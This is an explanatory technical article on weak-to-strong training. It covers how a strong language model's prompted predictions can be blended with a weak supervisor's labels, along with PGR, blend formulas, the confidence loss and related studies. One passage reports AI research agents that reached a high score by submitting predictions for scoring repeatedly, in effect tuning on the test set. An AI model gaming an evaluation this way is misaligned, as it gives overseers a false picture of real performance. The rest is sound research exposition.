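# Training a strong model on a blend of weak labels and its own prompted predictions

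## What is being blended, and why not train on the weak labels alone?

Weak-to-strong training fine-tunes a capable language model, the strong student, on labels from a less capable source, the weak supervisor. The student has already been pretrained on a large body of text, and fine-tuning adjusts it for one task, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct. The supervisor may be a smaller model or a person, and some of its labels are wrong. Blending is meant to correct those labels by combining the supervisor's label for each training example with the answer the student gives when prompted with the question. The student then trains on the combination.

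Interest in the problem comes from AI safety. Developers steer language models largely through human judgements of their output, which works as long as people can tell good output from bad. It would stop working if a model wrote a million lines of code too intricate for any reviewer to follow. Nobody could test this directly on superhuman models, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used an analogy in which a small model stands in for the human and a much larger one for the superhuman model.

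### The experiment and its score

For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues turned every item in 22 public classification datasets into a yes-or-no question. A multiple-choice question became several question-and-answer pairs, labelled 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. They split each dataset in half, keeping items about the same question or passage together, and fine-tuned a small pretrained model on the first half with the true labels. This model then labelled the second half, and they fine-tuned a large pretrained model on that half using only those weak labels. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true labels, and its score is the strong ceiling.

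The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the ceiling model 90%, and the student 75%, the student has closed 15 points of a 30-point gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A student at 60% would have a PGR of 0, and one at 57% would have a PGR of −0.1. PGR is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports this for 11 of the 19 kinds of image corruption in ImageNet-C, a benchmark of damaged photographs.

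PGR also divides by the gap between supervisor and ceiling, so when that gap is small, a slight difference in accuracy can produce an extreme PGR. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models, which score responses by how much people would prefer them. On one harmlessness dataset, a student beat its supervisor by 0.82 percentage points and got a PGR of about 1,000%, which implies a gap of less than a tenth of a point. On another dataset, a student fell 0.41 points short of its supervisor and got −89%. Neither PGR is very informative without the underlying accuracies.

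### Soft labels and cross-entropy

In the language tasks, the supervisor's label is a probability. A weak label of 0.7 means the small model assigns a 70% probability to "correct" and 30% to "incorrect". Burns and colleagues used these probabilities as soft targets instead of rounding them to 0 or 1.

Training then needs a penalty for missing a soft target, and the standard choice is cross-entropy. Write *q* for the target and *p* for the probability that the student gives to "correct":

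$$\text{loss} = -\left[\,q \log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

Le and colleagues derive the formula by imagining a label drawn at random, which is "correct" with probability *q*. The loss is the average, over such draws, of the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave to the drawn label. With a target of *q* = 0.7 and natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the student predicts 0.5 and 1.39 if it predicts 0.99, because the 30% of draws labeled "incorrect" then add heavily to the average. The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the student predicts exactly 0.7.

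So the loss is lowest when the student reproduces the supervisor's probability, even on examples where the supervisor is wrong. Blending can keep the same loss function and change *q*.

### Reading an answer from a prompt

The other ingredient, the student's prompted prediction, needs no labels. For a set of science questions, Burns and colleagues described the task in a prompt and added the instruction "Respond with 1 if the answer is correct, and with 0 otherwise." A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The experimenter takes the probabilities of "1" and "0" and rescales them to sum to one. If "1" gets 0.30 and "0" gets 0.10, the prompted prediction is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75.

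Many researchers use the difference of the logarithms instead. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses the log-probability of a positive token such as "Yes" minus that of a negative one such as "No" as a truth score. In the example above, the difference is log 0.30 − log 0.10, or about 1.10. The logistic function turns this back into 0.75, so the two forms carry the same information.

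When the task is to choose between two responses, the tokens are usually "A" and "B", and both the order of the responses and the wording of the prompt can affect the answer. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) describes a method that computes log p(A) − log p(B) under several prompt templates, with the responses in both orders. Three templates, for example, would give six values. Their average shows which response the model favors, and their spread gives some idea of how much that answer depends on the phrasing.

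A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction and the question, while a few-shot prompt also includes some labelled examples. Neither changes the model's pretrained weights. Fine-tuning does, though in the OpenAI experiments its starting point was related to prompting. The researchers replaced the model's output layer with a two-way classifier and initialised it with the output weights for the tokens "0" and "1".

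### What the weak labels achieve alone

A student that fits the weak labels perfectly, on new questions as well as on the training set, gives the same answers as its supervisor, so it gets the same score and its PGR is 0. Burns and colleagues expect plain fine-tuning to end in this kind of imitation if training data is unlimited. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models, concludes that weak-to-strong training depends on the student not being too good at matching the weak labels, even though that is what it is trained to do.

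With limited data, a student trained only on weak labels usually outperforms its supervisor. Burns and colleagues call this method naive fine-tuning, and it worked in nearly every setting they tried, though the size of the gain depended heavily on the task. On language tasks, GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the performance gap. That figure is somewhat generous for the widest gaps, because the same paper reports a median performance gap recovered (PGR) of only about 25% for the smallest supervisor paired with the largest student. On reward modelling, with the comparison data behind ChatGPT, students usually recovered roughly 10% and almost never more than 20%. On chess puzzles, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size.

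Those results are from 2023, on models that OpenAI has long since replaced, but the pattern has held up fairly well. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B and got a positive PGR on all 21 datasets with a gap to close, although its default training loss already included a term that rewards confident answers. Wen and colleagues used a small model from the same Qwen family to supervise a newer 4-billion-parameter student. Two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, including training on weak labels, on a chat preference dataset and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. AI agents working on the same problem later reached 0.97, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect using the test set to search for better methods.

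Researchers still debate why a student should beat the labels it trains on. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts existing theories by their assumptions. Some assume that the student has more capacity than the supervisor, some that it has heavier or different regularisation (constraints that discourage complicated fits), and some that it stops training before it has learned the supervisor's errors. The paper's first model assumes none of these. The supervisor and student fit the same class of linear functions with no regularisation penalty, and the student trains to convergence on a finite set of inputs labelled by the supervisor. The number of weakly labelled examples is therefore central to this model, which fits the point about unlimited data.

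An experiment by Burns and colleagues shows that training on weak labels works much less well when the supervisor is easy to imitate. They added a sentence to every question stating the supervisor's verdict, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so the student could match the supervisor by copying that verdict. Average PGR fell to 0.002, from around 0.2 on the original tasks. The setup is artificial, since ordinary datasets don't include the supervisor's verdict in the question. But a large model trained on enormous amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting what a human labeller would say, so training it on human labels could resemble this experiment more than the original tasks.

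Even without that help, students copy a fair number of their supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues measured agreement, the fraction of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer, and found that it was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If the supervisor is right on 70 questions out of 100 and the student agrees with it on 80, the student must match at least 10 of the 30 wrong answers, even if it matches all 70 correct ones. This high agreement appeared on language tasks, chess and reward modelling. Encouragingly, larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them.

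### Why consult the student

If weak labels teach a student its supervisor's mistakes, the student's own predictions from before training might help correct them. The clearest evidence for this comes from chess. The models that Burns and colleagues used had seen many games between fairly strong players in pretraining, and could often produce the right first move of a puzzle when given just the moves leading up to it. The researchers then fine-tuned students on 50,000 puzzles labelled with the move that the weak supervisor considered most likely. In some cases, students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same-size model without fine-tuning. This result covers only some pairings on one task, and other students in the same paper gained from weak labels, but it shows that weak supervision can stop a model from using an ability that a prompt would have brought out.

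On language tasks, prompting compares better with fine-tuning as models get larger. With true labels as the examples, few-shot prompting was poor for most of the models Burns and colleagues tested, but for the largest it was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) removes the outside supervisor entirely by fine-tuning a pretrained model on labels that the model generated itself. On checking maths solutions, on TruthfulQA and on comparing assistant responses, this method matched training on true labels and beat training on labels from crowdworkers. It involves much more than reading predictions from one prompt, because it searches for a set of labels that cohere with one another. The result therefore shows that the information is in the model, but not that a simple prompt is enough to elicit it.

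Burns and colleagues note that their language benchmarks, or very similar questions, were probably in the pretraining data, and they conjecture that this inflates the results of prompting more than those of fine-tuning. Prompting might therefore do far worse on a task that nobody has written about. Prompted predictions can also carry too little signal. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their label-correcting methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, the gain was half a point, within the noise. They traced the failure to the base model's preferences between "A" and "B", which were too weak to correct much. They had tried only this single-token choice, and they suspect that a richer way of eliciting the answer would have done better.

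Blending is not guaranteed to work, even when both signals are informative. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that two biased sources of data do not, in general, combine into a consistent estimator, meaning one that converges on the right answer as the data grows. If the weak labels and the prompted predictions are biased in the same direction on a question, any average of the two is too. Blending is used in the hope that they are wrong on different questions, and that something in the numbers can be used to tell which one to trust.

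### Four ways to combine the two

A weak label might put the probability of "correct" at 0.7 while the strong model's prompted prediction puts it at 0.1. Researchers have resolved this kind of conflict in four ways.

A fixed blend is a weighted average. The experimenter chooses a mixing weight, uses it to compute a target between 0.1 and 0.7 before training starts, and keeps that target fixed. A moving target instead uses the student's prediction at the current training step, so it changes as the student learns. The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues uses a moving target, but first rounds the student's current prediction to 0 or 1.

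Outright replacement uses the strong model's own answer as the label when some test indicates that the answer is reliable, and keeps the weak label otherwise. The two are never averaged. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses this method, with a score for how likely the strong model is to know the answer to a given question.

Probabilistic combination treats the prompted prediction as a prior and the weak label as evidence that is sometimes wrong. The EM Posterior method in the study by Wen and colleagues estimates the weak labels' error rate separately for different kinds of example, then applies Bayes' rule. If the supervisor is close to guessing on questions like this one, its label of 0.7 barely moves the student's prediction of 0.1, but if it is nearly always right, the same label can reverse the student's answer.

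## How is a blended target computed, and when does it change the answer?

A fixed blend combines the weak label and the prompted prediction once, before training starts. In the formulas below, *w* is the weak label's probability for "yes", *p* is the frozen prompted prediction for "yes", and *s* is the student's current prediction during training.

### Three formulas

The linear blend is a weighted average, with the mixing weight α as the strong model's share:

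$$q_{\text{lin}} = (1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,p$$

The product rule multiplies the two probabilities for "yes", does the same for "no", and rescales so that the results sum to one:

$$q_{\text{prod}} = \frac{wp}{wp + (1-w)(1-p)}$$

The geometric mean also multiplies, but first raises each probability to the power of its weight:

$$q_{\text{geo}} = \frac{w^{1-\alpha}p^{\alpha}}{w^{1-\alpha}p^{\alpha} + (1-w)^{1-\alpha}(1-p)^{\alpha}}$$

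The last two are easier to follow in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". Log-odds are zero when both probabilities are 0.5, positive when "yes" is more likely, and negative when "no" is more likely. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, the linear rule averages probabilities and the geometric rule averages log-odds. The product adds the log-odds. *Softplus Regressions and Convex Polytopes* (2016) gives the general relation, in which the product is the geometric rule with every weight set to 1.

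Suppose the weak supervisor gives "yes" a probability of *w* = 0.30 and the strong model gives it *p* = 0.95. Their log-odds are about −0.85 and 2.94. The sum is 2.10, which converts to a probability of 0.89, and the average is 1.05, which converts to 0.74. The linear blend at α = 0.5 is 0.625. All three targets favour "yes", where the supervisor favoured "no", but with quite different confidence.

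| Weak label *w* | Prompted prediction *p* | Linear, α = 0.5 | Geometric, α = 0.5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.625 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.595 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.475 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

In the second row, both sources give 0.70. The two averages stay at 0.70, but the product rises to 0.84, which is reasonable if the sources are separate pieces of evidence. If both models learned the same pattern from similar training text, the product counts that evidence twice.

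### When the answer flips

When *w* is below 0.5 and *p* above it, the linear blend crosses 0.5 once

$$\alpha > \frac{0.5 - w}{p - w}$$

For probabilities of 0.30 and 0.95, the linear blend reaches 0.5 when α, the weight on 0.95, is 0.20/0.65, or about 0.31. The geometric mean reaches 0.5 at a lower weight, about 0.22, because 0.95 is further from even odds, relative to 0.30, in log-odds than in probability. At α = 0.25, the linear target is 0.46 and the geometric target is 0.53, so the two methods give opposite answers.

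At α = 0.5, the choice of rule can't change which answer the target favours on a yes-or-no question. All three rules favour "yes" exactly when *w* + *p* is greater than 1, so if the sources disagree, the target favours the answer of the more confident one. The choice of rule still affects how confident the target is.

When the weights are unequal, the two rules can give different answers if one source is nearly certain. Under the linear rule, *p* can contribute at most α, however sure the strong model is. A weak label of 0.30 therefore keeps the blended target below 0.5 for any α below about 0.29, and a hard label of 0 does so for any α below 0.5. The geometric rule has no such cap, so even a small weight on *p* can flip the answer if *p* is close enough to 1. But under this rule, a source with any weight at all can rule out an answer by giving it zero probability, which *Probabilistic Modeling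 of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the veto effect.

Classifiers rarely output an exact zero, but a very small probability from one source can still pull the geometric mean close to zero. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example in which one source assigns 0.001 and another 0.5. With equal weights, the geometric mean is about 0.03, while the linear average is about 0.25. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* cites evidence that geometric averaging typically does better than linear averaging on real-world data. It is doubtful that this carries over to a prompted language model, because a probability of 0.001 from such a model may just be overconfidence.

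With three or more answers, the rules can produce different top answers even at equal weights. Suppose the supervisor gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01, and the strong model gives them 0.01, 0.30 and 0.69. The linear blend has A and C tied at 0.35, ahead of B at 0.30. The product gives B about 0.87, because B is the only answer to which neither source gives a probability near zero.

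### What the loss does with a blended target

Neither logarithm in the cross-entropy formula depends on the target, so the loss on a linear blend splits into two ordinary losses. With CE(*s*, *q*) for the loss of prediction *s* against target *q*:

$$\text{CE}\big(s,\,(1-\alpha)w+\alpha p\big) = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(s,w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(s,p)$$

*Learning from Noisy Labels with Distillation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) used this identity to train image classifiers on unreliable tags, and Burns and colleagues use it to rewrite their confidence loss. The first term on the right is the loss for training on the weak labels alone. The second is lowest when *s* = *p*, so it penalises the student for moving away from its prompted predictions.

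That second term can also be described as a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes that minimising KL divergence is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy. The two differ only by the entropy of the target, which is constant here because *p* is frozen. So a fixed linear blend is weak-label training plus a penalty for drifting from the model's earlier answers.

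The gradient shows how the two terms interact. If *z* is the student's logit (its log-odds for "yes", before conversion to a probability), then

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{CE}}{\partial z} = s - q = (1-\alpha)(s-w) + \alpha(s-p)$$

Training moves *z* in the opposite direction to this gradient. If *w* = 0.30, *p* = 0.95, α = 0.5 and the student starts at its prompted answer of 0.95, the second term is zero at first, and the weak label pushes the prediction down with a gradient of 0.325. As the prediction falls, the first term shrinks and the second grows in the opposite direction, until they cancel at a prediction of 0.625. With the weak label alone, the initial gradient would be 0.65 and the prediction would fall to 0.30.

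The geometric mean has a matching interpretation, with the KL divergences taken in the other direction. A student reaches it by minimising the weighted sum of the divergences from its own distribution to each of the two sources.

### Confidence as a hidden weight

When α is 0.5 and the two sources disagree, the linear target favours the answer of the more confident source. In the last two rows of the table, the supervisor's probability for "yes" is 0.20, and only the strong model's probability for "yes", *p*, changes. At *p* = 0.99 the target is 0.595, so the answer is "yes". At *p* = 0.75 the target is 0.475, so the answer is "no", even though the strong model still favours "yes".

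This matters because anyone can change a model's confidence without changing its answers. The usual tool is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a number *T*. For a yes-or-no question this amounts to

$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 softens predictions towards 0.5, and one below 1 sharpens them towards 0 or 1. No positive temperature moves a prediction across 0.5, so the strong model's own accuracy stays the same. But a temperature of about 4.2 turns 0.99 into 0.75, which reverses the blended answer above. *Distilling Effective Supervision from Severe Label Noise* (2019) sharpens a model's averaged predictions with a temperature of 0.5. That would turn 0.75 into 0.90 and raise the blended target from 0.475 to 0.55.

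Under the geometric rule, the log-odds of *p* are multiplied by α in the target, so dividing them by a temperature *T* has exactly the same effect as changing that multiplier to α/*T*. Readers therefore need both α and *T* to know how much weight *p* received.

Li and colleagues tried several temperatures, found that performance was not sensitive to them, and left *T* at 1. But their second source was a classifier trained on clean images, and its confidence may have been better calibrated than a prompted model's.

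There is also some theoretical support for sharpening. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) studies a linear model that learns from noisy labels and is then retrained on its own soft predictions. The best soft labels for retraining were consistently more extreme than the first model's own probabilities. This shows that the probability that best describes a model's belief is not always the best one to train on, but the check covered only a few randomly chosen training examples in a very simple setting, so it is weak grounds for sharpening a language model.

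Some methods make the blend depend explicitly on confidence. *Training Classifiers that are Universally Robust to All Label Noise Levels* (2021) blends the teacher's prediction into the given label with a fixed weight when the teacher's highest probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise leaves the label unchanged.

A blend can also move every target in the right direction without correcting any labels. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) describes a student, trained on a teacher's soft labels, whose predictions shift in the correct direction but not far enough to cross 0.5. If the teacher gives a true "yes" 0.30 and the student gives it 0.40, any average of the two is still a "no". The paper addresses this with a mixing weight above 1, which extrapolates beyond the student. In this example, the weight would have to exceed 2, by the earlier flipping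 formula. Extrapolation would enlarge a shift in the wrong direction just as much, so its value depends on how strong the evidence is that the shift is a correction.

### Soft targets, hard labels and conflicting examples

Hardening a blended target discards its degree of doubt. Targets of 0.51 and 0.95 both become 1, so a disagreement that the blend barely settles trains the student as strongly as one it settles clearly. Suppose the student currently predicts 0.60 on an example with a target of 0.51. The soft target gives a gradient of 0.09 and lowers the prediction slightly, while the hardened target gives −0.40 and raises it.

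If both sources are hard labels before mixing, α alone determines which one gets more weight when they disagree. *ASSIST* (2022) works on dialogue state tracking, the task of recording what a user has asked for during a conversation. It blends noisy labels with an auxiliary model's answers, and both are one-hot, meaning that a single answer gets 1 and all others get 0. Where the two disagree, the auxiliary model's answer gets α and the noisy label gets 1 − α, so the noisy label has more weight in every disagreement if α is below 0.5 and less if α is above 0.5. The blended target is still soft, but its weights are the same for confident and marginal disagreements.

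Evidence from a related setting favours keeping the probabilities. *RED-CT* (2024) trained small classifiers on labels from prompted language models (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B), and soft labels built from the models' token probabilities improved the classifiers. The method passes each token probability through the logistic function. Taken literally, this softens the labels very heavily, since even a probability of 1 becomes 0.73. The result supports using soft labels from a prompt, but blending was not tested because there was no weak supervisor.

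A student learns from many examples at once. If it can't tell a group of examples apart, it has to give them all the same prediction, and the gradients *s* − *q* cancel when that prediction equals the group's average target. A more flexible student can fit each target more closely if some feature distinguishes the examples.

A blend can correct the student's answers without flipping any single target. For example, suppose the true answer to ten similar questions is "yes", and the supervisor labels six of them 0.20 and four of them 0.80. The average is 0.44, so a student that can't separate the questions answers "no" to all ten. Blending in a prompted prediction of 0.70 at α = 0.4 raises the six wrong labels only to 0.40, which is still "no", but it raises the average to 0.544, so the same student answers "yes" to all ten. A student that can separate the two groups would still get the six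 wrong. In the same way, a biased prompt can make the student wrong on a group it would otherwise get right.

In an appendix experiment, Burns and colleagues found that how much a student improved on its labels depended heavily on whether it could tell the mistaken labels from the correct ones. They trained linear classifiers on a mid-sized model's internal features for science questions. The supervisors saw only some of the features and the student saw all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly, and it barely improved on them. When the researchers instead made labels of the same accuracy by flipping true labels at random, the student did far better than its labels. They also added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's accuracy and no more, so averaging had removed the random flips but not the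 supervisor's systematic errors. A prompted prediction is most useful for correcting those systematic errors, provided it doesn't share them.

### How much error a fixed weight can remove

Li and colleagues derive a best weight for the linear blend. They measure each source by its average squared distance from the true label. If the two errors are independent, then in the notation used here the best weight is

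$$\alpha = \frac{R_w}{R_w + R_p}$$

where *R*<sub>w</sub> is the weak label's squared error and *R*<sub>p</sub> that of the other source. If these are 0.20 and 0.10, the best α is 0.67 and the blend's error is 0.067, lower than either source alone.

The formula is too optimistic for yes-or-no labels, because it holds only if the product of the two errors averages to zero. Both sources can err only downwards when the true answer is "yes" and only upwards when it is "no", so the product is never negative. If two sources give hard labels that are wrong on 20% and 10% of questions, independently of each other, both are wrong on 2%, and the lowest error a blend can reach is about 0.075, compared with 0.10 for the better source alone. The improvement shrinks as the sources share more mistakes, and it disappears if one source's mistakes include all of the other's.

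The formula is right to give the other source more weight as the weak labels get worse. *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for a student trained on a mixture of noisy labels and a teacher's predictions. In linear regression, more weight on the teacher makes the estimate vary less with the random noise but adds bias, and the teacher becomes more useful as the noise grows. That teacher learned from the same noisy labels, whereas a zero-shot prediction has the advantage that it was made without any exposure to the supervisor's errors. However, it carries whatever bias the prompt has.

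### Little direct testing

The simplest test of blending would be to freeze the strong model's zero-shot or few-shot predictions, mix them with weak labels at several values of α from 0 to 1, and fine-tune a fresh student at each value. A middle value that beat both weak labels alone (α = 0) and prompted predictions alone (α = 1) would show that blending helps. A literature search found no such sweep in language models or in models that combine images and text, so the available evidence comes from designs that differ from this one in at least one important way.

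Li and colleagues use the most similar method, a fixed linear blend of noisy labels and a frozen model's predictions. They report that it beat competing methods on photographs of sports, species and artifacts with naturally noisy labels, and that the student consistently outperformed the frozen model. But the frozen model had trained on a small set of clean labels, whereas a prompted prediction relies on pretraining and an instruction.

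EleutherAI tested fixed targets that came entirely from the strong model. In one experiment, a trained student relabelled its own training set, and a fresh copy then trained on the new labels. Two rounds brought no consistent improvement over the original student. In another, the targets came from simple classifiers fitted to the weak labels on Llama 3 8B's internal activations, and on many datasets the results were worse than with ordinary weak-label training. Both kinds of target came from models already trained on the weak labels, so these results provide little evidence about predictions made before fine-tuning.

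*Noise-Robust Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Language Models via External Guidance*, which its publication page dates to 2023, gets nearer to a prompted blend.

The method targets examples on which neither a prompted language model nor the smaller model being trained is confident. It keeps the given label at full weight in the loss and adds a term that grows with the two models' confidence in each answer. This term raises the target's total above one, so the example also counts for more in training. Part of the added term changes as the smaller model learns.

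Work on images and audio uses frozen zero-shot predictions for purposes other than blending. *CLIPCleaner* (2024) uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to select which noisily labelled images to train on. The resulting classifier beat CLIP's zero-shot predictions on most of its datasets, which suggests that noisy labels can add something to a frozen prediction. *Multi-label audio classification with a noisy zero-shot teacher* (2024) changes labels when a zero-shot audio model confidently contradicts them. That helped, and leaving out labels that the model contradicted with low confidence helped further. With an earlier method for finding missing labels, correcting those labels hurt performance, but dropping them from training helped. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) uses smaller image models to supervise CLIP and reserves a fifth of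 the weakly labelled data for tuning, which is nearly everything a direct test of blending would need.

The most recent related method combines predictions by multiplying probabilities. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds a target for each token from three frozen models: the strong base model, a small model with some added skill, and a still weaker small model. It adds α times the difference between the two small models' logits to the strong model's logits. For example, suppose there are two possible tokens and α = 1. If the strong model gives one token a probability of 0.60, the better small model 0.30 and the worse one 0.10, the target for that token is about 0.85. The target is higher than the strong model's 0.60 because the better small model gives the token a higher probability than the worse one does, even though both probabilities are low. Where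 the small models agree, the target is the strong model's own prediction.

The student, Qwen3-8B, rose from 17.0% to 51.8% average accuracy on four competition maths benchmarks when the small pair was a 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. Training directly on the small expert's predictions gave 46.5%, and the expert itself scored 48.8%. On code, the student rose from 57.6% to 60.9%, just short of the expert's 61.5%. With a pair of ordinary base models, both weaker than the student, the student reached 23.0% on maths and 58.8% on code. Yu and colleagues expect too small an α to give too weak a signal and too large an α to distort the target. These results show that training on a target anchored to a frozen strong model can beat imitating a weaker one. But the method needs the second small model, so the gains can't be credited to mixing a weak label with a prompted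 prediction.

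## What happens when the student's changing predictions enter the target?

A frozen prompted prediction can't improve, but the student may come to answer better during training than it did when prompted, because it learns what the task is from thousands of weak labels. A moving target uses the student's current prediction instead, so the target can improve too. However, the student then trains partly on its own output, so an early mistake can become part of later targets.

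### Earlier work on noisy labels

Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, used moving targets for image recognition. They reasoned that a wrong label usually conflicts with how the network classifies similar images. If the network gives such labels less weight, it becomes a more coherent classifier and gets better at detecting wrong labels. They also warned that too much scepticism about the labels could produce a "delusional agent".

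They compared two versions of bootstrapping. Soft bootstrapping mixes the given label with the network's current probabilities. Hard bootstrapping first sets the top class's probability to 1 and the rest to 0. The hard version did better in their comparisons. On handwritten digits with systematically swapped labels, it gave a large improvement, while the soft version was only slightly better than ordinary training. On recognising emotions in faces, ordinary training reached 85.3%, soft bootstrapping 85.6% and hard bootstrapping 86.8%. The two versions were closer on finding people in photographs where annotators had missed many of them. Average precision rose from 30.9% with ordinary training to 43.6% with the soft version and 44.6% with the hard one.

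On the digits, the best mixing weights were low, at 0.2 for the hard version and 0.05 for the soft one. Reed and colleagues also started from a network that had already been trained on the noisy labels, so its predictions were reasonable by the time they entered the target.

A related idea is entropy minimisation, which Grandvalet and Bengio proposed in 2004 for training on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled examples. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. For a yes-or-no question, it is highest, at 0.69, when the prediction is 0.5, and falls to zero as the prediction approaches 0 or 1. Reed and colleagues describe the method as adding a term to the usual loss that encourages confident predictions on the unlabelled examples, without specifying which answer the model should be confident in.

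### The confidence loss, step by step

Burns and colleagues built their confidence loss on both ideas. With *s* for the student's current probability of "yes", *w* for the weak label and α for the mixing weight, each training step on a batch of 32 examples works like this:

1. Compute *s* for every example in the batch.
2. Choose a threshold *t* so that exactly half of the predictions are above it.
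3. Harden each prediction: *h* = 1 if *s* is above *t*, and *h* = 0 otherwise.
4. Compute the blended target for each example:

$$q = (1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,h$$

5. Update the student with the ordinary cross-entropy loss against *q*.

The mixing weight rises linearly from 0 over the first 20% of training, then stays at 0.5, or at 0.75 for the largest students.

The threshold in step 2 often differs from 0.5. Suppose a batch has four examples, with predictions of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40. A threshold of 0.5 would turn three into "yes". The half-batch rule puts the threshold between 0.70 and 0.80, so 0.70 becomes a "no". This corrects a student that leans towards "yes" on everything, but it assumes that half of the true answers are "yes". That was true of the OpenAI language tasks, because the researchers had balanced the classes. For unbalanced data, they say the proportion should come from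 the weak model's predictions. The rule made little difference for most pairs of models and most datasets, but it helped significantly in a few settings.

The gradual increase in α matters because the student starts with a new output layer and no carefully written prompt, so its first predictions may have little to do with the task. While α is close to 0, the student trains almost entirely on the weak labels, so it learns something about the task before its own predictions have much weight in the target.

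### Why the prediction has to be hardened

It might seem simpler to skip step 3 and mix in *s* itself. Recall that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, with respect to the student's logit, is the prediction minus the target. If the software treats the target as a constant, which is the usual practice, the gradient becomes

$$s - \big[(1-\alpha)w + \alpha s\big] = (1-\alpha)(s-w)$$

This is the gradient for training on the weak label alone, multiplied by 1 − α, so it is still zero only when *s* = *w*. At α = 0.5, the student moves towards the supervisor's probability at half the speed but ends up in the same place. In practice, even the speed may not change, because Adam, a very common training algorithm, rescales its steps to cancel a constant factor in the gradient.

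The result is different if the software also differentiates through the target. EleutherAI writes out this case, in which the student's share of the loss becomes its own entropy, so soft mixing turns into entropy minimisation. With *z* for the logit, the gradient is then

$$(1-\alpha)(s-w) - \alpha\,z\,s(1-s)$$

The second term pushes the prediction away from 0.5, towards whichever answer the student already favours, but the push is zero at exactly 0.5 and weak nearby. With a weak label of 0.30 and α = 0.5, it is never strong enough to hold the student at "yes", so the prediction ends at about 0.10 wherever it starts. This is a more confident version of the supervisor's answer. With this weak label, the student can settle on "yes" only if α exceeds about 0.69.

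Hardening removes this dependence on how the software treats the target. A small change in *s* doesn't change *h* unless the prediction is at the threshold, so there is no gradient to pass through. Hardening also means that a student whose prediction barely favours "yes" is pushed all the way towards 1, just as a nearly certain student is.

In early experiments, Burns and colleagues tried an entropy term and a similar term based on the squared distance from 0.5. Both helped when the researchers trained only a linear classifier on the model's internal features. With full fine-tuning, both generally did worse than the hardened version.

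### Two stable answers to the same question

With a hardened target, the student's final prediction can depend on which side of the threshold it starts on. Suppose the weak label is 0.30, α is 0.5 and the threshold is fixed at 0.5. If the student's prediction is below 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0, or 0.15. If it is above 0.5, the target is 0.15 + 0.5, or 0.65. Both targets are stable predictions. A student that starts at 0.45 moves down to 0.15, and one that starts at 0.60 moves up to 0.65.

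By contrast, a frozen prediction of 0.60 would give a linear blend of 0.45, which favors the more confident supervisor's "no". Hardening discards the student's confidence, so the target favors "yes" even when the student only marginally does.

For "yes" to be stable, the target on that side has to be above 0.5, which requires

$$\alpha > \frac{0.5 - w}{1 - w}$$

This is the flipping formula for a linear blend with the strong model's probability set to 1. For a weak label of 0.30, the critical value of α is about 0.29, and it rises towards 0.5 as the weak label approaches 0. Once α reaches 0.5, a weak label that is less than certain cannot move the student across the threshold by itself.

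The warm-up therefore affects how long a weak label can change the student's answer. If α rises to 0.5 over the first 20% of training, it passes 0.29 at about 11%. Until then, a weak label of 0.30 pulls the student towards "no" from any starting point. Afterwards, a student that still answers "yes" can continue to do so. A weak label of 0.05 has a critical value of 0.47, so it keeps pulling until about 19% of training. More confident weak labels therefore have longer to change the student's answer. The student can also keep a wrong answer when the weak label is right. If the true answer is "yes", the weak label is 0.90 and the student is still at 0.40 after the warm-up, its target is 0.45 and it continues to answer "no".

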